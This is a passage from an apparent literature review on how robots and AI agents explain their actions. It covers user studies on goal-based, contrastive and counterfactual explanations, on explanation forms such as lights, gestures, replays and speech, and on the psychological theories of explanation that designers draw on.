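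*Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017) compared the explanations chosen by 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents at a camp for children with type 1 diabetes. A Nao robot (a small humanoid) described nine things it had done to help an imaginary child called Jimmy, and offered two explanations for each. For example, it had told Jimmy to take dextrose when his blood sugar was low, and explained this with either a belief (Jimmy doesn't yet know how to correct his blood sugar) or a goal (it wants to teach Jimmy to cope). Participants picked the explanation that best helped them understand the action.

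Children and adults both preferred goals. The median child chose the goal for six of the nine actions and the median adult for seven. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it amounts to one action in nine, so a robot that adjusted its explanations to age would hardly change what it said. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that adults want to know the purpose of what someone is teaching them, or that children are keener to take a robot's perspective. Everyone at the camp knew a lot about diabetes, so the overall preference for goals fits the idea that people familiar with a task prefer them. Participants had to pick one explanation, so the study can't show whether they would have preferred both.

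#### Surprising actions in the kitchen

Goals did very badly in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, the survey in which 33 people read about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected. In the paper's main example, the user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and the robot goes to the dishwasher first. An explanation can point out that the dishwasher door is closed and that the robot is going to open it. Participants rated six kinds of explanation from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful):

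| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key facts about the situation | 4.38 |
| The key facts and an unnecessary later action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of its intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

This may be consistent with the result from the diabetes camp. The kitchen robot gave its overall goal, which the user already knew from giving the order. The Nao gave the goal directly above the action, which partly explained why it had spoken to Jimmy. Leaving out the important fact also lowered ratings much more than adding unimportant ones. An unnecessary action lowered them by 0.3 points and a long list of beliefs by 0.5, while giving only the goal lowered them by nearly 3.

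In the same survey, each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. One more point would therefore raise a 50% probability of wanting one to about 77%. The estimate is based on 120 answers from 33 people, and answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the published range of 1.9 to 5.6.

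The researchers used these results to write two algorithms. In the first, the robot keeps a list for each action of what people expect it to do next. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it to the list. Each user can have a separate list, because the person who asked the robot to clean the kitchen knows why it is going there, while a housemate may not. The second algorithm gathers the conditions behind the robot's current intention and the steps it will take to change them, such as opening a closed door.

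This is a simple way to make explanations user-aware, but it assumes that an action needs explaining only once. If the robot later goes to the dishwasher first for a different reason, it will not explain the new reason. The researchers ran the algorithms in a simulated household but did not show the resulting explanations to users.

### How a foil shortens an explanation

An agent can also use the question to decide what to leave out. People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers "why did you do X instead of F?", where F is called the foil. Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full explanation.

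In the coffee example, this reduces the six reasons to two when the foil is getting a colleague's card. Either card would have got the agent kitchen coffee, so it doesn't need to mention that goal or that a staff card was available. It can also leave out Ann's absence and its preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee, because these explain why it chose the kitchen, which the questioner takes for granted. The remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and preferred using that one.

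The algorithm drops the goals and conditions that lie above both X and F in the goal-plan tree. It keeps the reasons for the choice made where the paths to X and F separate, and the reasons further down the path to X. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, Winikoff argues that someone who asks about X presumably found nothing odd about the steps before it.

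The drop from six reasons to two is a favourable case, since how much shorter the explanation gets depends on the foil. If the user asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, the two paths separate at the top of the tree, and Winikoff's rules keep all six reasons, including Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the shop. If the user names no foil, the algorithm considers every alternative that the agent could have started on and keeps any reason that matters for at least one of them. In the coffee example, that again leaves all six.

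Winikoff used 1,000 randomly generated trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations typically are than full ones. Each tree had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, similar to the tree of the pancake-making cook. A program compared the two types of explanation for every action in every tree, with each possible foil. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive explanation stopped growing, so the difference increased as full explanations got longer. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

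The algorithm creates a contrastive explanation by removing reasons from the full one, so the result can't be longer, and the test could measure only how much shorter it is. The random trees used in the test also have no meaning, and only people can judge whether the right reasons are left.

### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff ran an online study in which participants read six short scenarios, three about a pancake robot and three about rescue drones. One group received full explanations, another contrastive explanations, and a third none. Winikoff excluded 30 of the 161 responses for failed attention checks and another 27 because two measures of trust disagreed too much, which left 104, or about 35 per group. Excluding people for their answers about trust is a slight concern because trust was one of the main outcomes.

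Contrastive explanations led to higher trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the contrastive group's median trust was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drones, about half a point above the full-explanation group's, and both differences were statistically significant. The two groups did not differ in how they rated the quality of the explanations, or in whether they found the level of detail about right. In one of six scenarios, the contrastive group felt they understood the system better (p = 0.04), but with six tests, at least one result like this turns up by chance about a quarter of the time.

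At the end, all the participants, including those who had seen no explanations, compared the two versions for each scenario.

| What the robot or drone did | Reasons in full version | Reasons in contrastive version | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | 1 | Contrastive |
| Mixed the batter by hand | 3 | 1 | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | 4 | 1 | Full |
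| Flew towards a charging station | 4 | 1 | Full |
| Handed over supplies | 7 | 3 | No clear preference |
| Flew to the depot for supplies | 7 | 2 | Opinions split |

In both scenarios where people preferred the full version, the software had chosen a foil that probably didn't occur to them. For the pancake, the foil was tossing it in the air, so the contrastive explanation was that the robot had a spatula. This leaves out the more important fact that the first side was done. Winikoff gives this mismatch as a plausible reason for the result.

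The drone's explanation has the same problem. The drone had agreed to guide a first responder, but its battery was low and it flew towards a charger. The foil was that the drone would charge its battery right away, so the contrastive explanation was that it wasn't at the charging station yet. Someone who wondered why the drone had left the responder waiting would want to hear about the low battery, but the filter had removed that reason. Winikoff advises letting users name the foil themselves, which the survey did not allow.

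#### Why explanations did not raise trust

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Median trust in the group without explanations was 3.33 for the pancake robot and 3.5 for the drones, in both cases between the medians of the other two groups. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who read full explanations were less convinced that the system had done the right thing than people who read none.

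Winikoff suspects that explanations lower trust when they are too long or complex, but length alone doesn't fit the results very well. The two explanations that lowered trust had four reasons each, while those with seven reasons had no significant effect. The content may matter more. One reason in the drone's full explanation was that it had received no new requests, which sounds odd when the drone is flying away from a request it has accepted.

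The scenarios also gave most of the reasons before participants learned what the robot or drone had done. Participants read that there was no mixer, that the first side of the pancake was ready, or that the battery was low. The group without explanations therefore already knew much of what the others were told, and the actions were mostly sensible. Kaptein's *Explaining Robot Behaviour* reports that children may follow a robot's suggestions more often when it doesn't explain them. One suggestion from that line of work is that hearing things they already know puts people off. Winikoff's study is good evidence that unnecessary explanations can backfire, but it provides little evidence about explanations that tell people something new.

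### What to tell car passengers

Contrastive explanations may help with some tasks and not others. *Towards Accountability* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) compared several types of explanation for the behaviour of self-driving cars in a study with 101 people. According to Winikoff's summary, participants who received contrastive explanations understood the car no better than those who received plain "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. This makes sense, because blame depends largely on what the car could have done instead. *Why Not Explain* (Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues), also with 101 participants, examined how explanations affect factors that determine trust and found advantages for explanations that state causes.

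Explanations for passengers can also differ in how specific they are, even when they give the same number of reasons. A car might say it is slowing down for a vehicle or for a bus. If the vehicle is a van, only the second explanation reveals the mistake. Developers want to know about such errors, but it is less clear that passengers do, since confusing a van with a bus may not affect the driving. Omeiza and colleagues tested whether passengers are better off with abstract or specific explanations in *A Transparency Paradox* (2024).

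Omeiza's *My final DPhil thesis is now available for download* describes an experiment with 39 participants in a physical driving simulator, which varied the specificity of the explanations and the accuracy of the car's perception. Specificity had no significant effect on how safe passengers felt. How much they wanted to take over control differed between abstract explanations and specific ones from a car that made many perception errors, but not significantly between specific explanations from cars with many and few errors.

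A study of 39 people can easily miss a moderate effect, so the result for safety does not show that specificity is irrelevant. The best outcome is also unclear. If a car perceives its surroundings badly, a passenger who wants to take over may be right, and a vague explanation that keeps the passenger calm would then do harm.

### Causes or remedies in a smart home

People sometimes care less about why a system did something than about how to get it to do something else. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for another outcome. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) presents a program that produces such explanations for smart homes and offices, which switch devices on and off according to fixed rules. These systems are simpler than most agents in this field, but they confuse their users in similar ways.

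The program looks for a small change that would have led to the outcome the user expected. It rules out changes nobody can make, such as to the weather, and sets of more than three changes. It then ranks the remaining options, favouring those that involve few changes, recent events, few side effects on other devices, and the removal of something unusual.

This is hard to get right, and the paper's own example appears to contain a mistake. Alice enters her living room and is surprised that the lamp is on. One rule turns it on after 5 p.m., another turns it on after sunset, and a third turns it off when the room is empty. The resulting explanation is "The lamp would have been off if the room had been empty." But the third rule's priority is between those of the other two, so one of them would have overridden it and kept the lamp on. The explanation would also be of little use to Alice, who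 presumably wants to be in the room.

Trapp and colleagues compared causal and counterfactual explanations by interviewing 17 people they knew. Participants looked at six illustrated scenes in which a device did something confusing, and ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. They did not prefer either type of explanation overall. They rated the causal ones much clearer (4.24 against 2.94 out of 5) and the content of both about equally useful (3.53 for causal and 3.65 for counterfactual).

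People tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change something and could learn how from the explanation. The evidence for this is thin, because causal explanations did best in the first scenes, so the effect of time pressure is hard to separate from that of practice. The quality of the explanations also varied. In one scene, the causal explanation for a silent speaker was "no rule was executed", which gives the user almost no information, while the counterfactual one at least included the fact that a meeting was going on.

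Trapp and colleagues' participants generally ranked "no explanation" last, whereas Winikoff's participants trusted the systems about as much without explanations as with them. The two studies tested different things, since Trapp and colleagues had people rank explanations side by side and Winikoff compared separate groups. Trapp and colleagues also chose scenes that would confuse people, and few people need an explanation for an obvious action, such as a robot opening the cupboard while making pancakes.

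Participants' general preferences also mattered. Before showing the scenes, Trapp and colleagues asked them whether they preferred short or detailed explanations, and reasons or solutions. Those who wanted short explanations and solutions tended to choose counterfactuals, while those who wanted detail and reasons tended to choose causes. With 17 people this is only a hint, but it suggests that a system could easily adapt its explanations to users by asking what they want during setup.

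## In what form do explanations reach the user?

Text is the most common form of explanation. Of the 62 papers that Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed in 2019, 47% present explanations as text, 21% as graphics (such as images and graphs), 11% as logs, 11% as expressive motion, 7% as coloured lights and 3% as speech. The low figure for speech is surprising, since people working alongside a robot often have no time to look at a screen. Communicating explanations was the most common future challenge identified in the papers, at 29%.

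Text is also the most common form in the later review of robots, where Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues class 14 of the 22 papers they cover as textual, three as visual, three as mixed and two as numerical. These classes are rather loose. Speech has no separate class, and the chances of success that Cruz and colleagues' robot would report count as text, while those in Schroeter and colleagues' follow-up count as numbers.

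In 16 of the 22 papers, the system explains itself in answer to a question. Eleven of the 22 systems explain themselves in real time, and only two of those do so without waiting for a question. Of the other 11, four explain what the robot is going to do before it starts.

Text is popular because it is easy to produce and can express a condition, a preference or a rejected alternative, which is hard to do with a picture and probably impossible with a light. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 papers on robots and virtual characters and found the same preference for words. Twelve use text and five use speech, compared with ten that use movement and six that use images (some papers count more than once). But Wallkötter and colleagues suspect that people can take in some other cues faster than a sentence, which they have to interpret.

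Some of those cues require a body. A robot with an arm can point at the object it means, whereas a program has to describe it or mark it on a picture. A robot can also turn its head towards something that confuses it, or reach for a cup legibly, so that the movement also communicates its goal. Wallkötter and colleagues expected to find robots that explain themselves with beeps as well, but found none.

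### Lights and gestures

In *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights*, Baraka and Veloso (2018) put coloured lights on CoBot, a robot that carries objects and escorts visitors around a building. CoBot can't operate lifts, so it has to ask people for help. Speech and screens often fail here because people may be too far away to hear or read the message, and a spoken sentence is over in seconds. A strip of lights is visible from a distance and stays on as long as the message applies.

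The robot's software checks which of several situations the robot is in and picks a matching light pattern. It can also use a number to adjust the pattern, so that a bar of light fills up as the robot gets closer to its destination. If several situations apply at once, the software shows the one that comes first in a fixed order: a blocked path, then a request for help at a lift, then escorting someone.

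Baraka and Veloso chose the light patterns by showing videos of the robot to 38 people with a background in robotics, design or engineering. The most popular choices were a slow, siren-like pattern in soft blue for a robot waiting for help, a red light that comes on quickly and fades slowly for a blocked path, and a bar that fills from the bottom to show progress. Agreement was only moderate; 53% chose red for the blocked path and 39% chose soft blue for waiting.

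The favourite colours for the progress bar were red and green. Once the robot was in service, people confused the red with the signal for a blocked path, so Baraka and Veloso replaced it with dark blue. A second strip, which indicates turns and speed, shows red when the robot drives fast, so red can still mean either a blocked path or high speed.

Lights on a robot help people most when the scene offers few other clues to what it is doing. Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso (2016), in *Enhancing human understanding of a mobile robot's state and actions*, tested three light patterns in nine scenarios and found that they helped people work out from afar what the robot was doing in such scenes. *The Power of Color* (2018), a later paper on coloured light in robotics, reports that these lights significantly affected both the accuracy of people's guesses and their trust in robots.

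Still, a light shows a robot's state without giving the reason for it. People can see that CoBot is stuck, but not why it doesn't go around the obstacle. That may be enough for the person standing in its way, who only needs to step aside, but not for someone who wants to know why a delivery is late.

Gestures have a similar limitation. Han, Yanco and Phillips, in *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, showed 366 people a video of a robot that had to hand over a cup just out of its reach. The robot reacted with one of six combinations of looking, pointing and shaking its head. The researchers concluded that arm movement and gaze alone may not tell people enough to understand the robot's behaviour. When the robot shook its head, people found its behaviour more unexpected. In a live demonstration described in *ExpressMM* (2026), people found a mobile robot with an arm to be expressive overall,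 but gave mixed ratings to some of its cues, such as appearing attentive while the user spoke.

### Replays and annotated pictures

Explaining a past action is harder if the scene has since changed. A robot can't point at an object that someone has taken away, and describing the object in words may not be enough. People often act out what happened in such cases. *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (Han, Williams and Yanco, 2022) describes a system that lets robots do the same.

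The system uses a behaviour tree to divide what the robot did into steps, which the robot can then repeat. To replay a grasp, for example, the robot looks at the table again, reaches above the spot, mimes picking something up and returns to its starting position. The robot can also replay a drive that included a detour, as well as sounds, speech and projected images. In one example, the robot had mistaken a wood chip for a gearbox part. The replayed arm movement shows where it reached, and a green projection shows the object it mistook for the part.

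Han and Yanco's Replay-Project-Say (2023) combines three forms of explanation. The robot repeats its head and arm movements, projects an image onto the scene and speaks. Each form supplies something the others lack. Movement shows exactly what the robot did and where, but a mistaken grasp looks much like a correct one. The projection can show what the robot detected, and speech can state the cause. The main drawback is probably time, since a replay may take as long as the original action and the robot can't do other work meanwhile. The delay is easier to justify when someone is investigating a fault than when a user has a quick question.

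Pictures are especially useful for explaining routes. All three systems that Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues class as mixed deal with navigation. One of them, which Halilovic and Lindner published in 2023, explains a robot's choices with pictures and text. It uses LIME, a general XAI method that changes parts of an input to see which ones affect the output. The system combines LIME with an ontology and qualitative spatial reasoning, which works with relations such as "left of" instead of coordinates.

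These methods work well with pictures and text. A picture can show the route and highlight the obstacle that affected it, which would take several sentences to describe. Text can name the obstacle and explain how it affected the route, which highlighting can't do. Because the user needs a screen and time to look at it, these explanations work better for someone supervising the robot than for someone walking towards it.

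### Conversations about a plan

A fixed explanation may leave the user with another question. Conversation lets the user ask it, and language models have made conversation much easier to provide. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such conversation helps people plan. Of 131 people recruited online, 65 used an interface with fixed, templated questions and answers, and 66 used one based on a language model.

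Participants had 15 minutes to plan an afternoon for a family, choosing from 19 goals that could not all fit. Each goal was worth points, and participants earned a bonus for getting close to the maximum total of 27. The planning software didn't have the point values, so it could explain which goals were compatible but could not recommend a plan.

The explanations describe conflicts and corrections. A conflict is a set of goals that can't all be achieved together, though dropping any one of them makes the rest possible. A correction is a set of goals to drop so that all the others can be achieved, with no goal dropped unnecessarily. Suppose the parents want to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. The only conflict is between cooking and the match, and the two corrections are to drop one or the other. The task in the study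 had 224 conflicts and 313 corrections, far too many to read through.

People in the template group picked a question from a list, such as why the plan did not include a certain goal, and received all the relevant conflicts or corrections. The other group could type any question or click a suggested one. A language model translated the question into a formal query, conventional software computed the answer, and a language model put the answer into words. Besch and colleagues' wheelchair-mounted arm divides the work in a similar way.

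| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean points (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached 27 points | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Mean time in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Mean number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The language model did not significantly improve people's plans, but the group that used it rated the explanations significantly better for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier. Within this group, people who asked more questions also scored higher (r = 0.33, p = 0.007), while the template group showed no such relationship. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that conversation benefits those who engage with it. An equally possible explanation is that more motivated people both asked more questions and planned better, although it is then unclear why the template group didn't show the same relationship.

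Even the better ratings are hard to attribute to conversation, because the two interfaces differed in several other ways. The language model suggested questions, a feature the researchers added after people in a pilot study struggled to think of any. About 62% of the questions in this group came from the suggestions, though this share may be off because the paper's total of 1,679 questions is inconsistent with an average of 11.4 from 66 people. A single question could also trigger many queries. For example, one popular suggestion asked whether any other goal would fit, and the software checked every remaining goal. The average participant's 11.4 questions led to 41.7 queries, so people in this group probably got more information despite asking half as many questions. The language model could also select and summarise the answers, while the templates listed everything.

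Many people hardly conversed with the system. Half of the exchanges ended after one question and one answer, though some went on much longer. A template interface with suggested questions and a button for checking all the remaining goals might have worked just as well.

A language model also adds a step where errors can occur. When the researchers checked 100 questions by hand, the model had correctly identified the type of question and the goals in 91 of them. They did not measure whether the summaries, which can be fluent but wrong, matched the computed answers.

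### Spoken directions from a guide robot

Some users can't see a screen or a light. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot led people along a hallway by a rigid handle while explaining its movements aloud. Two of the twelve participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted and wore eye masks. A language model wrote the explanations, each limited to eight words.

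Each participant walked with the robot six times, twice in each of three conditions. After each walk, they answered seven questions about their satisfaction with the explanations and 14 about trust, all on a five-point scale.

| Condition | Information given to the language model | Time between explanations | Mean satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obstacles | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| 2 | Obstacles and planned route | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
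| 3 | Obstacles over a longer period and planned route | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

Young and colleagues conclude that combining obstacles with the planned route works best, but their results support this only weakly. Condition 2 differs from condition 1 mainly in that the robot also has information about its route, and the difference in satisfaction has a p-value of 0.023. The usual correction for comparing three pairs of conditions multiplies each p-value by three, which raises this one to about 0.07, so the difference is no longer significant.

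Overall satisfaction was significantly higher in condition 2 than in condition 3 (p = 0.013, or 0.038 after correction), and no other conditions differed significantly. In both, the robot had information about the obstacles and the route, but in condition 3 it spoke more often and used a longer record from its camera. The simplest interpretation is that people disliked hearing something new every two seconds. Trust was also higher in condition 2 (3.81 against 3.49), but not significantly so after correction (p = 0.021, or 0.063 corrected).

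Even the finding about frequency may not hold for the people the robot is meant for. Sighted participants found the frequent comments overwhelming, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report this. They liked hearing about an obstacle first from a distance and again when it was close. They also preferred words such as "near" to exact distances, which some sighted participants found more useful. Two people are too few to establish a difference, but people used to navigating by sound might plausibly want more of it than sighted people who have just put on an eye mask.

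This study used only spoken explanations, so it can't show whether speech works better than another form. A guide robot could also signal a turn through the handle, and Young and colleagues plan to add touch feedback.

### The same content in different forms

To test whether an explanation's form matters, researchers have to give people the same information in different forms. Wallkötter and colleagues found little research comparing one cue with another, and existing comparisons often show no significant difference.

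In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024) compared four forms of explanation in person with 24 participants. A Fetch robot put two blocks on a tray and then failed at a third. There were four kinds of failure: the block was too far away, it was too large, it slipped from the gripper, or the robot reached for a block that didn't exist. The robot then looked at the spot. In three of the four conditions, it also moved its arm, projected an image or spoke. Each participant saw every failure once and every form once.

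Participants thought speech was the closest to how a person would explain the same failure. But speech was also the only form that stated the cause. When the block was too far away, the robot said, "My arm cannot reach the block", whereas if it only looked at the block, people had to work out the cause themselves. The study therefore can't show whether people preferred the voice or the information.

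The results for individual failures suggest that the information in an explanation matters. Participants rated how unexpected the robot's behaviour was, and these ratings differed significantly between forms only for the block that didn't exist, where speech differed from both looking alone and projection. In the speech condition, the robot said that its camera wasn't working, while the projection only put a red square where the robot had seen a block. For the block out of reach, the projection showed an arc marking the limit of the arm's reach, which conveys much the same as the spoken sentence, and the ratings did not differ significantly. This fits the idea that form matters little once content is equal. However, only six people saw each combination of failure and form, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

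Sauer, Sauer and Mertens (2021), in *Zoomorphic Gestures for Communicating Cobot States*, came closer to separating form from content. They compared three ways for an industrial robot to show its state: light displays, abstract gestures, and gestures based on the body language of dogs. Factories are often too noisy for speech, and lights may be hard to see. They checked the designs in a first study with 93 people, then compared them in a second with 214. People understood both kinds of gesture more easily than the lights, and they clearly preferred the dog-like ones. Form can therefore matter when a robot is communicating a simple state. None of these studies gave one group a robot's reason in speech and another group the same sentence on a screen, though that would be just as easy to do.

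## Which theories of human explanation do designers draw on?

Most designers of explainable agents have not drawn on any theory of human explanation. In the 2019 review by Anjomshoae and colleagues, 39 of the 62 papers did not base their explanations on a theory from psychology, philosophy or social science. The rest relied mostly on folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, and on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. The review gives their shares as 30% and 27% in its text but 32% and 28% in a chart. Either way, fewer than ten papers used each theory. A few others used colour psychology for robots with lights, or hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a human task down into goals and steps.

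### Beliefs, desires and valuings

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a strategy for predicting what something will do. You treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe given its situation and what it should want given its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict that it will protect its queen without knowing its code. Dennett contrasts this with predicting from the laws of physics, or from what a device was designed to do, as people do with an alarm clock.

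Anjomshoae and colleagues describe the intentional stance as a tendency to treat objects as if they were human, which differs slightly from Dennett's idea. The chess player needn't think the computer resembles a person in any other way, but does have to treat it as rational. Datteri (2026) argues that researchers who study how people predict robots should therefore check both whether people attribute beliefs and desires to a robot and whether they expect these to guide its behaviour rationally.

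Theory of mind is the more general ability to attribute mental states to others. Psychologists often test it with false beliefs. For example, someone moves a ball while a second person isn't watching, and the participant has to say where the second person will look for it. The ability matters to designers because users attribute mental states to robots, and because a robot needs something similar to work out what a user doesn't know, as in model reconciliation.

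The psychologist Bertram Malle developed the most detailed account of how people explain behaviour. It starts by distinguishing intentional from unintentional behaviour. People explain unintentional behaviour by mere causes, as in "she slipped because the floor was wet". They usually explain intentional behaviour by the agent's reasons, which are beliefs, desires and valuings (positive or negative attitudes). For example, a woman might water her plants because she believes the soil is dry, wants to keep them alive and likes having them around.

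People can also explain an intentional action by what led to the reasons, such as the woman's childhood on a farm, or by what made the action possible, such as a free afternoon. Thellman and de Graaf add in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that people also choose a linguistic form. "She thought the soil was dry" marks the belief with the verb "thought", while "the soil was dry" gives the same reason without it.

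Winikoff's algorithm for BDI agents collects the three types of reason in Malle's theory. The theory is less useful for a reinforcement learning agent, since it doesn't help a designer identify a belief in a table of Q-values.

### Miller's synthesis

Malle's theory covers the kinds of reasons people give, but a robot may have dozens of each kind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four main conclusions for AI researchers.

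1. Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the alternative.
2. Explanations are selected. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they are good at picking one or two causes out of very many.
3. Causes matter more than probabilities. An explanation should be true, but a statistical generalisation is unsatisfying unless a causal explanation comes with it.
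4. Explanations are social. They pass on knowledge in a conversation or other interaction, so they depend on what the explainer thinks the listener already believes.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, illustrate the first conclusion with the example of Mr Jones, who opens a window because he is hot. "Because he is hot" is a poor answer for someone who wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either. It is also a poor answer for someone who wonders why Ms Smith, who was sitting closer to the window, didn't open it. A contrastive question can be easier to answer than a plain one, because the explainer needs to know only what makes the difference between the two cases.

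They also list some biases that affect which causes people select. When people imagine how an event could have turned out differently, they tend to change causes that were recent, abnormal or controllable. A program could use these preferences to search a long chain of causes without examining every link. Trapp and colleagues' smart-home program ranks its explanations similarly, favouring recent and unusual events.

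The third conclusion poses a problem for some existing work. Cruz and colleagues' robot would explain a left turn by giving the probability that it leads to the goal, but on Miller's account the user would also want to know why left is the better choice, such as because there is an obstacle on the right.

Research has also found that people prefer simple explanations even when a more complicated one is more likely to be true. A designer who follows this preference too closely could build a robot whose explanations are well liked but wrong.

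### One action, four explanations

An example of how the theories differ in practice is Sakai and Nagai's household robot, which goes to the pantry because the user's brother drank the last cold drink. The sentences below are illustrations, since none of the theories prescribes wording.

| Theory | What it suggests including | What the robot could say |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | A goal and a belief that make the action rational | "I want to bring you a drink, and I believe there is one in the pantry." |
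| Theory of mind | Whatever the user is missing or has wrong | "You may think there are drinks in the refrigerator, but there are none left." |
| Malle's theory | The robot's beliefs, desires and valuings | "I want to bring you a cold drink. The refrigerator has none, and I prefer adding ice to making you wait." |
| Miller's synthesis | The one or two causes that explain why it chose the pantry over the refrigerator | "Your brother drank the last cold one." |

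The first answer is true and rational but doesn't help much, because the user still doesn't know what was wrong with the refrigerator. Dennett's intentional stance is a theory of prediction, so it gives no advice on what to leave out of an explanation. Malle's theory gives a fuller answer. A designer could also use it to decide when the robot should not give reasons at all. If the robot had rolled into the pantry because a wheel slipped, it should state that cause and not invent a purpose.

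The last answer is the shortest, but it works only if the user was thinking of the refrigerator. The robot also still has to do the hardest part, working out that the brother's drink is the relevant fact. Thellman and de Graaf similarly argue that knowing a robot has some desire that an action might satisfy doesn't explain the action, and that identifying the right desire takes a lot of common-sense knowledge.

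Miller, Howe and Sonenberg advise against using two well-known theories that XAI papers sometimes cite. In the first, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim treat an explanation as a logical deduction from general laws. In the second, Harold Kelley proposes that people find causes by noticing what varies with an effect. Later researchers found serious problems with both as accounts of how people explain things.

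### Citing a theory and using it

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg suspected that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves instead of for users. To check, they scanned the 23 papers on a reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The list was made up of related work that the organisers had asked people to send in, not the workshop's own papers, and some of it was much older, including a paper from 1991. Miller and his co-authors left out one, a survey of cognitive science research, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be on topic.

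| Use of research on human explanation | Papers (of 17) |
|---|---|
| No relevant citation | 11 |
| Cited it | 4 |
| Built on it | 1 |
| Unclear, because they couldn't find one reference | 1 |

Three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. Four of the other 14 used data from studies of human behaviour in their evaluations.

Five papers cited or built on social science and four others tested explanations with people, but none did both. Two of the five that used social science had nothing to test, including a survey that was the only paper credited with building on the research. Chakraborti and colleagues' paper on model reconciliation cited relevant social science but did not test explanations with people. Langley and colleagues' proposal for explainable agency cited no social science.

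The sample is small and informal, and many of the papers are about classifiers or other systems that don't pursue goals. The scan also doesn't show that work without theory is bad. The paper that reports the scan praises a well-known method for explaining classifiers because its developers, who cited no social science, ran their own experiments to learn how people judge explanations.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, looked at 253 XAI papers whose titles or abstracts suggested some evaluation with people. Five of the 11 that cited the 2017 scan did not follow its advice to evaluate explanations with people. Suh and colleagues also wrongly report that none of the 23 papers in the scan included any empirical testing. They checked only whether papers tested explanations with people and left the use of social science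 for future work, so their figures don't show how often researchers apply the theories they cite.

### Do people explain robots as they explain people?

The case for using these theories assumes that people understand robots in roughly the way they understand each other. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle tested this in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019) by analysing how people explained behaviour in their own words. According to Thellman and de Graaf's summary, people spontaneously use the same folk-psychological tools for robots as for humans.

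In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, Datteri (2025) points out that the experiment was not explicitly designed to find out what people really believe about robots' minds. Someone who says a robot "wanted" to get past may mean it no more literally than a driver who says the car doesn't want to start. This may not matter much to a designer, since the user understands the sentence either way.

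In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) asked 180 people in the UK what explanations they would expect from a household robot. Each participant saw a picture of one of three robots: Toyota's HSR, which looks like a machine with an arm; the small humanoid Nao; or Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. They then wrote an explanation for each of ten household actions.

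Most of these referred to what Kopecka and Such call mental capacities, such as perceiving, thinking or desiring. The share was 64% for HSR, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation with human-like appearance was weak (ρ = 0.18, p = 0.018), and they ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the effect of appearance is uncertain. People also more often described HSR as scanning things or using sensors, where they might have said another robot saw or noticed those things.

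The high percentages depend on a broad definition. "The fridge was empty" counts as a reference to perception, and "To keep the plant healthy" as a reference to desire, although neither mentions a mental state. This fits Malle's theory, which treats both as reasons without a mental verb. But by the same rule, "the room was cold" would be a mentalistic explanation of a thermostat's behavior. The study is therefore better evidence of which facts people expect to hear (the situation and the action's purpose) than of whether they see a mind in the machine. It also had no group that explained a human's actions, so it can't show how similar explanations of human and machine actions are.

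Only two of the 1,800 explanations explicitly mentioned an alternative action. This is consistent with Miller's argument that the contrast is often implicit, and it means that an agent can't count on people to name the alternative.

### What people ask robots

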